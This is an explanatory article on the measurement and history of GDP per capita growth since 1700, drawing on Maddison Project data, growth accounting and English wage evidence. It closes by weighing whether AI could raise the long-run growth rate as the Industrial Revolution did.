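# Growth of GDP per capita since 1700, and whether AI will steepen it again

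## What is GDP per capita, and what would count as a new inflection?

Gross domestic product (GDP) per capita is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, divided by its population. It is the usual measure of average income, because whatever an economy produces and sells is income to somebody. It barely grew for most of history, then began to rise in north-western Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. In the richest economies, it has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years. Economists now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will raise that rate again. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the trend in world GDP per capita since 1950 with published estimates of AI's effect, which range from a marginal change to growth that keeps speeding up. Economists disagree partly about facts and models, and partly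 because they mean different things by "faster growth".

### Output, prices and people

GDP counts only final goods and services. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $5, GDP rises by $5, not $8, because the price of the bread already includes the flour and the wheat. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* gives two ways to calculate the same total. One adds up value added, which is the value of each producer's output minus the value of the goods and services used to make it (here $1, $1 and $3). The other adds up spending by consumers, investors and government, plus exports minus imports.

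GDP per capita counts a restaurant meal but not the same meal cooked at home. It also leaves out free time and, as an average, doesn't show how income is distributed. CORE Econ's textbook unit *History's hockey stick* also gives the example of Indonesia, where GDP grew by 7.1 percent a year between 1971 and 1984. Subtracting the oil, forest and soil that the country used up would have cut that rate to 4.0 percent. Such an omission changes the growth rate only if its size changes relative to output, as it did in Indonesia. Health can also change independently of income. Marginal Revolution University's *Growth Rates Are Crucial* puts GDP per capita in Bangladesh and Uganda at about the level of the United States in 1800, yet life expectancy in every country today is higher than it was in the richest countries then.

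Rising prices also make output appear to grow faster than it does. If the money value of output rises by 5 percent in a year while prices rise by 3 percent, the quantity of output has risen by only about 1.9 percent. Economists call the 5 percent nominal growth and the 1.9 percent real growth, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports real growth as its headline number. If the population also grew by 0.5 percent, real GDP per capita rose by about 1.4 percent. When population is growing, total GDP therefore grows faster than GDP per capita, whether for one country or the world.

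Comparing countries also requires adjusting for differences in price levels. A haircut in Delhi costs far less than one in New York, so converting rupees at the market exchange rate makes Indians look poorer than they are. Purchasing-power parities (PPPs) are conversion rates that remove these differences. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program* estimates them by collecting prices for comparable goods and services, and its 2021 round covered 176 economies. The resulting unit is the international dollar, which buys the same quantity and quality of goods everywhere.

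PPPs are suited to comparing places at one date. They are a poor guide to growth over time, and the World Bank advises users to take a country's growth from its own national accounts. Long historical series have to both compare countries and track their growth. Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* uses a series from the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economic historian Angus Maddison. The series uses 1990 PPPs for every year up to 1990, 2011 PPPs from 2011 onward, and a smooth link in between. Comparisons of how rich two countries were in 1700 therefore depend on price comparisons from the late twentieth century.

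### Productivity and growth accounting

GDP per capita can rise because people work more hours or because they produce more in each hour. Growth from extra hours eventually stops, because there are only so many workers and so many hours in a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook defines labour productivity as real output divided by hours worked.

Workers may produce more per hour simply because they have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this by comparing output with capital and labour together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of two workers, Alice and Bob, who each complete a mile of work a day. Bob has an excavator, and his output per unit of labour is five times Alice's. His lead shrinks when the excavator is also counted as an input.

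The method for separating these sources, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 paper by the American economist Robert Solow. It starts from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), in which output Q depends on capital K, labour L and a technology term A that makes both more productive. Solow showed that the growth of A can be calculated from things statisticians observe:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

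The shares are the fractions of income that go to each input, and they sum to one. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and capital earns 30 percent of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 points of growth (0.3 × 4) and labour for 0.7 (0.7 × 1). The remaining 1.1 points are TFP growth. Labour productivity rises by 2 percent, of which 1.1 points come from TFP and 0.9 from capital deepening (more capital per hour worked). In real data, a third term covers changes in the skill and experience of the workforce.

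TFP is a residual, and the calculation assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output). It therefore includes the effects of better management, larger factories and measurement error as well as new technology. The split between capital and TFP matters for AI because data centres and software are capital, so a boom in building them can raise labour productivity for years without raising TFP.

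*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) applies a version of the method to the United States since the 1950s. Of 2 percent annual growth in GDP per person, 1.3 points came from TFP, 0.5 from education and other human capital, and 0.2 from a rising share of the population in work. Capital contributed nothing, compared with 0.9 points in the example above, because Jones measures capital relative to output. This version attributes the effect of investment that only keeps pace with the economy to whatever made the economy grow.

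### Doubling times and the shape of a chart

Small differences in growth rates compound into very large differences in income. Income that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Multiple after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 347 | 1.05 |
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3 percent | 23 | 2.1 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 3.4 |
| 15 percent | 5 | 33 |
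| 30 percent | 2.6 | 706 |

At 0.2 percent a year, nobody would notice growth within a lifetime. At 2 percent, children end up about twice as rich as their parents were at the same age. Marginal Revolution University calculates that if the United States had grown by 1 percent a year since 1800, its income today would be about what it actually was in 1940. At 3 percent, it would have reached today's level in 1917.

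The rule of 70, a common shortcut, estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 2 percent but less well at high rates. At 30 percent, it gives 2.3 years, when the true figure is 2.6. (CORE Econ's *Measuring economic growth* mistakenly says that the rule overestimates doubling times when growth is fast.) In the same unit's example of why compounding matters, China's GDP per capita rose by 814 percent between 1960 and 2010. Dividing by 50 gives 16 percent a year, but the compound rate, the constant rate that would take income from the first figure to the last, was 4.5 percent. South Korea's figures for the same period imply about 6.2 percent. Both countries began far behind the richest economies and could adopt existing technology, which a frontier economy, one already among the most productive of its time, cannot do.

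Compounding also makes a constant growth rate look like a rising one. Two percent of $4,000 is $80, and two percent of $64,000 is $1,280. Steady growth therefore appears as a steepening curve on an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of dollars. On a chart of 500 years of steady 2 percent growth, the line appears to lie flat for centuries and then shoot up near the right-hand edge. If the chart ends at year 300 instead, the same bend appears just before year 300, even though the growth rate never changed.

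Economists avoid this by drawing long series on a logarithmic (or ratio) scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount, such as $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $8,000. Growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper line, and a change in the growth rate as a kink. Jones shows that American GDP per person since the 1870s, drawn this way, stays very close to a straight line with a slope of 2 percent a year. The takeoff, the earlier shift from near-zero to sustained growth, is still visible on this scale because the growth rate itself rose.

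### Level effects and growth effects

An invention can make an economy richer without making it grow faster in the long run. If AI eventually lets the economy produce 10 percent more than it otherwise would, and growth then returns to 2 percent, AI has had a level effect. On a logarithmic chart, the line shifts upward and then runs parallel to its old path. A growth effect makes the line permanently steeper. If growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and stays there, income is 10 percent above the old path after about ten years and 63 percent above it after fifty, and the gap keeps widening. Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, counted this distinction among the basic contributions of the standard growth model.

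The two are hard to tell apart while they are happening. If the 10 percent gain arrives evenly over a decade, measured growth runs at about 3 percent each year, as it would under the growth effect. The difference shows only in the following decade, when growth either falls back or stays at about 3 percent. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, partly because of information technology, and an observer in 2000 could easily have taken this for a new trend. Growth fell back around the financial crisis of 2007–09.

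Ten-year forecasts have the same ambiguity. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article by Wynne and Derr, considers a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. If the boost then ends, output is about 3 percent higher than it would have been. The estimated difference in GDP per capita by 2050 is a few thousand dollars. An inflection is a lasting rise in the growth rate, which a ten-year forecast cannot establish.

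### Four outcomes for AI

The takeoff can serve as the standard of comparison. Growth in output per person rose from about 0.2 percent a year to about 2 percent, an increase of 1.8 percentage points, or tenfold. In an economy that already grows at 2 percent, the same percentage-point increase would bring growth to 3.8 percent, while the same proportional increase would bring it to 20 percent. Most of the disagreement over whether AI could "repeat the Industrial Revolution" is about growth rates between those two.

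| Outcome for frontier GDP per capita | Years to double | Rise over 2 percent growth | Comparable to the takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost of under one point | More than 23 | Less than 1.5 times | No |
| Growth of 4 to 5 percent | 14 to 18 | 2 to 2.5 times | In absolute terms only |
| Sustained double-digit growth | About 7 or less | 5 times or more | In absolute terms; in proportion from about 20 percent |
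| Growth that keeps accelerating | Ever shorter | No upper limit while it lasts | Beyond it on both measures, if it lasts |

A lasting boost of 0.8 points would still be an inflection, though less than half the size of the takeoff in points. Growth of 4 to 5 percent would pass the absolute test, though it sounds modest beside talk of explosive growth. A strength of the absolute test is that equal rises in points have similar effects on income relative to the old path. Raising growth from 0.2 to 2 percent for a century makes an economy about six times as rich as it would otherwise have been, and raising it from 2 to 3.8 percent has almost the same effect. The proportional test is also less reliable because it depends on the growth rate before the takeoff, which is small and badly measured. If that rate was 0.1 percent, growth rose twentyfold in the takeoff, and the proportional test would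 now require growth of 40 percent, while the threshold for the absolute test would hardly change.

The proportional test captures how far the pace of change shifted, which percentage points miss. The takeoff cut the doubling time of income from centuries to decades, and a second tenfold rise in the growth rate would cut it to under four years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same tenfold steps to describe growth in gross world product, the output of the whole world, which went from 0.03 to 0.3 and then to 3 percent a year. The next step would be 30 percent, which is also Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth. That figure is for total output, so it includes population growth.

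Even 30 percent a year is ordinary exponential growth if the rate stays constant. In the last outcome in the table, the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) illustrates the difference with machines that build more machines. If machines can do all the work of building more machines, output can grow rapidly at a constant rate. If they also get better at building, their number doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on. That path curves upward on a logarithmic chart.

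An economy could pass through several of these outcomes in turn. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents simulations of a model by Jones and Tonetti in which growth eventually becomes very fast, but the acceleration is gradual because tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. Growth of 3 or 4 percent in some future year would therefore fit a temporary boost, a new steady rate or the early part of an acceleration.

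The 2 percent baseline is not guaranteed either. Electricity, engines and computers all arrived without visibly changing the long-run American growth rate, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that they were needed just to keep it at 2 percent. The same could be true of AI. If growth would otherwise have slowed to 1 percent and AI added one percentage point, the gain would be large, but growth would stay at 2 percent and the chart would show no new inflection.

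## How much has output per person grown since 1700?

Output per person in Britain was about 15 times as high in 2016 as in 1700. In the United States, it rose twentyfold between 1820 and 2016. China and India were poorer in 1950 than in 1700, so all their net growth since 1700 came after 1950. These figures come from the Maddison Project Database, the most widely used source for incomes before 1950. The latest edition, *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. The table below uses the 2020 edition, mostly as Bolt and van Zanden presented it in a chapter for the OECD. Amounts are in international dollars at 2011 prices. Brackets show average annual percentage growth since the previous date.

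| Year | Britain | Netherlands | United States | China | India | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 2,412 | 3,377 | – | 1,543* | 1,162* | – |
| 1820 | 3,306 (0.3) | 3,006 (−0.1) | 2,674* | 1,070* (−0.3) | 827* (−0.3) | 1,174* |
| 1870 | 5,829 (1.1) | 4,422 (0.8) | 4,803* (1.2) | 945* (−0.2) | 850* (0.1) | 1,498* (0.5) |
| 1913 | 8,212 (0.8) | 6,454 (0.9) | 10,108 (1.7) | 985* (0.1) | 1,073* (0.5) | 2,212* in 1900 (1.3) |
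| 1950 | 11,061 (0.8) | 9,558 (1.1) | 15,240 (1.1) | 799 (−0.6) | 987 (−0.2) | 3,351 (0.8) |
| 2000 | 31,946 (2.1) | 37,900 (2.8) | 45,886 (2.2) | 4,730 (3.6) | 2,753 (2.1) | 9,915 (2.2) |
| 2016 | 37,334 (1.0) | 45,600 (1.2) | 53,015 (0.9) | 12,569 (6.3) | 6,125 (5.1) | 14,700 (2.5) |

An asterisk marks an estimate that rests on thin or indirect evidence. The Chinese figures, for example, rise from 926 in 1800 to 1,070 in 1820, then fall to 858 in 1850, and some of that movement may come from joining different estimates. Two cells for 1700 are empty because research on the American colonies leaves out indigenous people, and because 1820 is the first year with estimates for every major region. The Dutch figure for 1700 covers only the province of Holland, so the fall by 1820 may partly reflect a change of territory.

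Measured growth also depends on the starting date. British output per person grew 1.1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870 but 0.8 percent a year from 1800 to 1870, because Britain was slightly poorer in 1820 than in 1800.

World output per person almost doubled in the roughly 80 years after 1820, then doubled in the 60 years after 1900 and again in the 40 years after 1960. *The Maddison Project* (University of Groningen, 2024) puts the rise between 1820 and 2020 at 1,271 percent, which made the average person almost 14 times as rich. Maddison's own rough estimates imply that world output per person grew by less than 0.1 percent a year from 1700 to 1820.

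### Rebuilding GDP from old records

No country has official statistics covering all of GDP before 1900, so historians have to reconstruct it. Britain has the best records. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry describes how he and four co-authors built annual accounts for 1270 to 1870, which cover only England before 1700.

They estimated agriculture, industry and services separately. For crops, they multiplied the area under each crop by its yield per acre. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors, then from inventories of farmers' estates and, from 1720, also from farmers' own accounts. For industry, they used whatever evidence survived, such as exports of woollen cloth, the capacity of blast furnaces, duties on tin and the number of book titles. They estimated much of commerce from shipping and trade records, and government services from government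 revenue. There was too little evidence on housing and domestic service, so they assumed that both grew in line with population.

To add the three sectors together, the team weighted each by its size, starting from a detailed table of the British economy in 1841 and working backwards using each sector's output and prices. They then divided the total by population and found that GDP per capita grew 0.18 percent a year from the 1270s to 1700 and 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870.

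The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated British GDP by adding up wages, land rents and the income from capital. Many records of daily wages survive, but they rarely include the number of days worked, so Clark assumed that this number stayed the same. If the daily wage is flat while the working year lengthens from 200 to 250 days, a worker's annual income rises by 25 percent, but Clark's method would show no change.

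Broadberry argues that a long rise in working days explains why GDP per capita grew while daily real wages did not, and cites later research comparing daily wages with annual contracts. He is defending his own series against a rival, but the problem with assuming a fixed working year is real. If he is right, some of the growth before 1870 came from people giving up free time, not from producing more per hour. (How far stagnant wages count against early growth is a separate dispute.)

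Italy, Spain and several other countries have fewer usable records. Historians there often estimate how much food people ate and treat that as farm output. In one version, by Robert Allen, a 10 percent rise in income raises food consumption per person by about 5 percent, while a 10 percent rise in food prices lowers it by about 6 percent. The share of people living in towns then stands in for the rest of the economy:

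total output = farm output ÷ (1 − non-farm share of output)

If farm output is 80 and a fifth of the population lives in towns, estimated total output is 100. If the urban share rises to 30 percent and farm output stays the same, the estimate rises to 114. It rises by the same amount whether the new townspeople are weavers, servants or soldiers, unless the historian corrects for their occupations.

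Some researchers publish margins of error for their own estimates. The stated margin for the Dutch series is within 5 percent for 1650 to 1750 and 5 to 15 percent for 1750 to 1807. The Chinese series also has a stated margin of 5 percent for 1690 to 1840, even though Bolt and van Zanden rate East Asian evidence for 1820 as only moderate. These margins are judgements, and Broadberry calls their statistical basis "somewhat tenuous".

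An error of 15 percent in the estimate for 1700 matters much more for growth before 1820 than for growth over the whole period. If Britain's true income in 1700 was within 15 percent of the estimate, it grew between 0.15 and 0.4 percent a year up to 1820, and rose 13- to 18-fold by 2016. Coverage has also improved. Maddison's original data had 158 observations for the years before 1820, and according to Our World in Data the 2023 edition has close to 2,800.

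### How benchmarks change early incomes

Reconstructed accounts show how fast each country grew, but not how rich it was compared with others. To compare incomes, historians use purchasing-power parities from a single benchmark year, then project each country's income backwards using its growth rates. Any change to a country's benchmark income therefore changes its income in every earlier year by the same percentage. Using prices from 2011 instead of 1990 lowers China's income in 2011 by 23 percent and, with the same growth rates, lowers its income in 1820 by 23 percent too.

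Lowering the estimate of a country's past growth raises the estimate of its early income. The economist Harry Wu estimated that China grew more slowly after 1952 than its official statistics show. Since the benchmark fixes China's recent income, slower growth means that China must have been richer in the 1950s than the official growth rates imply. Bolt and van Zanden adopted Wu's figures partly because the official rates put Chinese incomes before the 1950s too low for people to have survived on.

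Even for a single year, a comparison of two countries' output per person has no unique answer, because it depends on which country's typical purchases are used to compare prices. The results differ because people buy more of what is cheap at home. *Rebasing 'Maddison'* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard calculation, which uses both countries' purchases. If country A's basket costs twice as much in country B as in A, and B's basket costs 1.5 times as much, the Fisher index takes the geometric mean, √(2 × 1.5), and puts prices in B at about 1.7 times those in A. With many countries, a further step averages over all the indirect comparisons, so that comparing A with B through C gives the same answer as comparing them directly.

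The further back a projection runs from its benchmark year, the less that year's basket of goods resembles what people bought. In Bolt and colleagues' estimates, projecting back from 2011 prices makes Switzerland in 1872 more than 50 percent richer than the United States, while a series that uses several benchmarks, including historical ones, puts it at 67 percent of the American level. They recommended the series with several benchmarks for comparing income levels and the one projected from 2011 prices for comparing growth rates.

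Bolt and van Zanden later tested three approaches against independent comparisons of incomes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Projections from 1990 prices accounted for 65 percent of the variation in those comparisons, while 2011 prices and a multiple-benchmark method each accounted for about 57 percent. The 2011 prices also implied that Iraq was the richest country in the world in 1820. A country's income can fall below what people need to survive during a famine, but it can't stay there for decades. The multiple-benchmark method put 2.6 percent of all observations below that level, compared with 1 percent for the 1990 prices.

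The current database therefore keeps Maddison's 1990 benchmark for early incomes. It also corrects the comparison between Britain and the United States, as Bolt and van Zanden explain in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024). Maddison's figures had the United States overtaking Britain in the early twentieth century. A detailed comparison for 1907–09 puts American income already 26 percent above Britain's, and projecting back from there moves the overtaking to about 1880. The correction also lowers the estimate of later American growth, because the country starts from a higher level. In the table, American growth from 1870 to 2016 averages 1.7 percent a year, a little below the usual figure of 2 percent.

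### The gap between countries

In 1820, western Europe and its "offshoots" (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were about three times as rich per person as eastern Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. Britain had about three times China's income per person. By 1950, it had 14 times China's, and the United States had 15 times India's. The gap widened mostly because the West kept growing while Chinese and Indian incomes hardly moved.

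Scholars disagree about when Europe first became richer than Asia. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the richest parts of China were as rich as the richest parts of Europe until after 1800. Italy and the Netherlands were ahead of China as a whole centuries earlier, but that doesn't settle the question, because China had 160 million people in 1600 and the Netherlands had 1.5 million. A fairer comparison is with a single rich region of China, such as the Yangzi delta around modern Shanghai.

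Income in the Yangzi delta was about half the Dutch level in the 1820s. Broadberry assumes that income in China's leading region was always about 75 percent above the national average, as it was in the delta then. On that assumption, a significant gap opened only after 1700. Pomeranz now accepts that it opened in the eighteenth century. The assumption is strong, but studies of real wages and urbanisation point to the same period.

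Japan was the first Asian country to catch up. Its income per person was 1,580 dollars in 1870, a third of the American level, and had roughly tripled by 1940. War then destroyed much of the gain, but Japan grew by more than 8 percent a year between 1950 and 1970. By 1990 it had reached 81 percent of the American level, though it has slipped back since. South Korea and Taiwan followed Japan, then China and later India. China regained its estimated 1700 income per person only in the 1970s, but by 2016 Britain's was just three times China's, the same ratio as in 1820.

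Sub-Saharan Africa fell further behind the western offshoots, which were three times as rich as the region in 1820, 11 times in 1950 and 15 times in 2016. The region's early figures are the least reliable of any, and nearly all of its country estimates start in 1950. Average income in the poorest countries today is below 1,000 dollars a year, and Our World in Data puts average income in the richest at more than 50 times that.

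Bolt and van Zanden calculate world growth in two ways, weighting each country by its GDP or by its population. Weighted by GDP, growth peaked at 3.1 percent a year in the 1960s and was 2.9 percent in 2000–2010. Weighted by population, which is closer to what the average person experienced, growth was fastest in 2000–2010, at 4.2 percent, mainly because poor countries were catching up. In the rich countries in the table, growth after 2000 was slower than in the half-century before.

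### Health, height and poverty

GDP per capita can overstate living standards, as in oil states such as Qatar, where it is far above what households consume. It can also understate them. In 1980, China's GDP per capita was about 1,900 dollars, less than Britain's in 1700, but its life expectancy was in the mid-sixties, compared with about 37 years in England around 1700. Vaccines, clean water and basic medical knowledge had reached China well before high incomes did.

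Worldwide, life expectancy at birth was around 30 years in 1800 and is now over 70. Much of the rise comes from fewer children dying. Roughly four in ten died before the age of five in 1800, compared with about one in 25 now. Most of these gains came after 1870, when growth in Britain was already under way. Average height fell for some decades in nineteenth-century Britain and the United States while GDP per capita was rising, probably because of crowded cities, disease and poorer diets. It later recovered, and western European men born around 1980 were about 11 centimetres taller than those born around 1870.

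Extreme poverty has followed average income more closely. The World Bank's poverty line of $1.90 a day at 2011 prices is $694 a year. In 1820, average income was only 1.7 times that amount worldwide and 1.2 times in India. Since a rich minority pulls the average up, most people must have lived close to the line or below it. By 2016, the world average was 21 times the line. The estimated share of people in extreme poverty fell from about three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth in the late 2010s.

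### The price of light

Real GDP also depends on how statisticians treat new goods. Suppose a household pays 10 cents for an evening of candlelight, and then an oil lamp appears that gives the same light for 2 cents. If a price index tracks candles until the household switches and lamp oil afterwards, and neither price changes, the index stays flat even though the cost of light has fallen by 80 percent. This happens because the index compares each product's current price with that product's earlier price, and never with the price of the product it replaced.

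The American economist William Nordhaus measured this error in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He priced light itself, in lumen-hours, rather than the candles, oil or electricity used to produce it. A tallow candle in 1800 gave less than 0.1 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 gave about 68. Wages also rose. An average worker in 1800 had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, about as much light as 80 candles give in an hour. In 1992, the same amount of light took less than half a second of work.

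Nordhaus found that conventional price indices overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of at least 900 since 1800, or about 3.6 percent a year. Real output figures therefore understated growth in the quantity of light by the same factor.

The error for the whole economy is much smaller. If light makes up 1 percent of spending, correcting its price adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. The total error depends on how many other goods changed as radically as light. Travel, medicine and communication changed about as much, while bread and haircuts changed far less. Nordhaus extended the estimate to other goods by sorting them according to how much technology had transformed them, which took a lot of guesswork. The direction of the error is clearer, because radically new goods were rarer before the eighteenth century. Price indices therefore probably understated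 growth by less then, and the real takeoff was probably steeper than the GDP figures show.

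## Did growth begin suddenly or gradually?

In England, where the records are best, growth began gradually. Productivity probably started to rise around 1600, but it rose very slowly for two centuries, then faster in the nineteenth century. Economists once thought growth jumped sharply between about 1760 and 1800, when inventors introduced spinning machines and better steam engines. Better estimates of output have since eliminated most of that jump, and evidence from wages and population now places the start of growth more than a century earlier.

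### Wages in a Malthusian economy

In a Malthusian economy (after the English economist Thomas Malthus), higher incomes raise population, and a larger population pushes incomes back down because the amount of land is fixed. Suppose ten families farm a valley and an eleventh arrives. The newcomers take poorer land, or everybody works the same fields harder, so output rises by less than a tenth and output per family falls. When people die, the survivors give up the worst land and each produces more, without any new tool or method.

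English wages followed this pattern for centuries. The Black Death of 1348 killed about a third of the population. Further plagues followed, and by 1450 England had half as many people as in 1300 and much higher real wages. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. The high wages of the fifteenth century came from a shortage of workers, and productivity had hardly changed.

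The pull back towards poverty was weak, however. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population needed more than a century to make up half of its losses. In their model, steady productivity growth pushes wages up until population growth cancels it out, which happens at

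log of long-run wage = constant + μ / (αγ)

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land in production, and γ is the response of population growth to income. With their estimates for England before 1760, productivity growth of 3 percent a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6 percent quadruples it. A Malthusian economy can therefore have golden ages lasting centuries, as in Song China or early modern Holland. Wages fall back slowly once productivity stops growing.

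### The sharp break and its revision

In 1962, the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which British growth jumped around 1800. Using their figures, Charles Feinstein calculated that total factor productivity grew by 0.2 percent a year from 1761 to 1800 and by 1.3 percent from 1801 to 1830. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found much slower growth. Crafts (2019) explains in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* that Deane and Cole had adjusted money incomes with an unsuitable price index. Broadberry's later accounts show slightly slower growth in the early nineteenth century than Crafts and Harley found.

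The table gives Crafts' updated figures, in percent a year.

| Period | Output | Output per hour worked | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |

If British output grew more slowly after 1800 than once estimated, it must have grown more before then. Feinstein's older figures show output growing by 2.7 percent a year from 1801 to 1830, but the table shows 1.62 percent. If the estimate for 1830 stays the same, output in 1800 must have been about 37 percent higher than the older growth rate implied. So Britain was already fairly rich before the factories spread.

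Growth in output per hour still jumps in the revised figures, but after 1830, when it almost quadrupled. The rates before then depend on uncertain estimates of working hours. In one alternative series, hours rose so much between 1760 and 1800 that output per hour would have fallen.

Growth could be slow despite famous inventions because they affected only a small part of the economy. An industry that produces 5 percent of output and whose productivity grows by 3 percent a year adds only 0.15 percentage points to national growth. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) calculated that steam power added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1830. Britain had about 160,000 steam horsepower in 1830, compared with 1.7 million in 1870. Research on employment has since shown that eighteenth-century Britain was more industrial than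 Crafts and Harley assumed. In a 2014 paper, Crafts concluded that productivity within industry had therefore grown faster than he and Harley had thought, but that their account of the whole economy still held.

### Reading productivity from wages

GDP estimates for early centuries combine many uncertain series. Bouscasse and colleagues instead used wages and population, which are among the best-recorded quantities of the period. Their simplest model has output Y depend on land Z, labour L and productivity A:

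Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

If employers hire workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage, the real wage is (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α. Since the amount of land doesn't change, taking logarithms gives

w = constant + a − αl

where w, a and l are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and labour. On a chart with population along the bottom and wages up the side, this is a downward-sloping line called the labour demand curve. Population growth moves the economy down along the line, while productivity growth shifts the whole line up.

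The estimate of the slope, α, comes from the Black Death. The plague cut the number of workers for reasons unrelated to English productivity, so the change in wages that followed shows how strongly wages responded to population. The calculation compares the 1340s with the 1360s, leaving out the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their earlier level. The resulting slope is 0.70, which means that a 10 percent larger population lowers wages by about 6.5 percent.

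Once the slope is known, the formula a = w + αl − constant gives productivity for every decade from 1250 to 1860. If the population grows by 20 percent and the wage stays the same, productivity must have risen by about 14 percent, because the wage would otherwise have fallen. The model also separates lasting changes from temporary ones, such as the effects of weather.

Bouscasse and colleagues allow the average growth rate to change twice. They set one change at 1810 in advance, so their results cannot show whether growth sped up suddenly then or over several decades. They estimate the date of the other change, allowing any date between 1550 and 1800, and find that 1600 is the most likely. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 59 percent, and before 1680 it is 73 percent.

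The estimated growth rates depend on how much the model includes. The table shows productivity growth in percent per decade.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The last row is their preferred estimate. Five percent a decade is about 0.5 percent a year. By comparison, British TFP grew 2.4 percent a year, or 27 percent a decade, between 1950 and 1973, according to Crafts' figures.

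The large drop from 16 to 5 percent comes from the treatment of land. England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million. If land had stayed as important as before, a tripling alone would have cut wages by more than half. Wages rose, so a model that holds land's importance (α) fixed implies very rapid productivity growth. But coal-fired steam engines were replacing draught animals, firewood and human muscle, which all needed land for fodder, timber or food. Land rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew very fast, and from this Bouscasse and colleagues infer that α fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860. At the 1860 value, a tripling of the population would cut wages by only about 39 percent, so much less productivity growth is needed to explain the rise in wages.

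How sudden the Industrial Revolution looks therefore depends partly on what counts as productivity. A steam engine that frees production from the limits of land is a new technology in any ordinary sense. Its whole effect counts as productivity growth in the simpler models, which show a sharp break, but much of it counts as structural change in the fuller model. The authors say the choice between the two descriptions depends on how detailed a model one wants.

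### How firm is the date of 1600?

The finding that there was no growth before the seventeenth century doesn't depend on the estimated slope. If population and wages were the same in 1630 as in 1300, productivity was the same too, whatever the value of α. The finding does depend on the size of the medieval population, for which the paper allows a peak of 4.5 to 6 million. Using 4.5 million instead of 6 million would make productivity in 1300 about 18 percent lower, leaving room for some growth by 1630. However, repeating the analysis with Broadberry's lower population figures gave very similar results.

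The rate after 1600 is less certain because it depends on the slope. A slope of 0.70 implies that land earned a large part of national income, 46 percent by one of the paper's calculations. The economic historian Robert Allen puts land's share in 1770 at only 22 percent. If the true slope were half as steep, the 20 percent population increase in the earlier example would imply productivity growth of about 7 percent instead of 14. However, people probably worked more days a year after 1600, and the extra labour would have pushed down daily wages. Allowing for this raises the model's estimate of productivity growth to 3 percent a decade before 1800 and 6 percent after 1810.

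The estimates also changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes a 2021 version with growth of 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810. In a March 2023 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues put it at 3 percent a decade from 1600 to 1760. The starting date stayed at 1600.

Other evidence points to roughly the same time. The share of English workers in agriculture was stable in the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied workers on annual contracts and found that growth began in the late sixteenth century. According to the Adam Smith Institute, a British think tank, Humphries and Weisdorf attribute the early growth to longer working years, so this growth need not reflect higher productivity.

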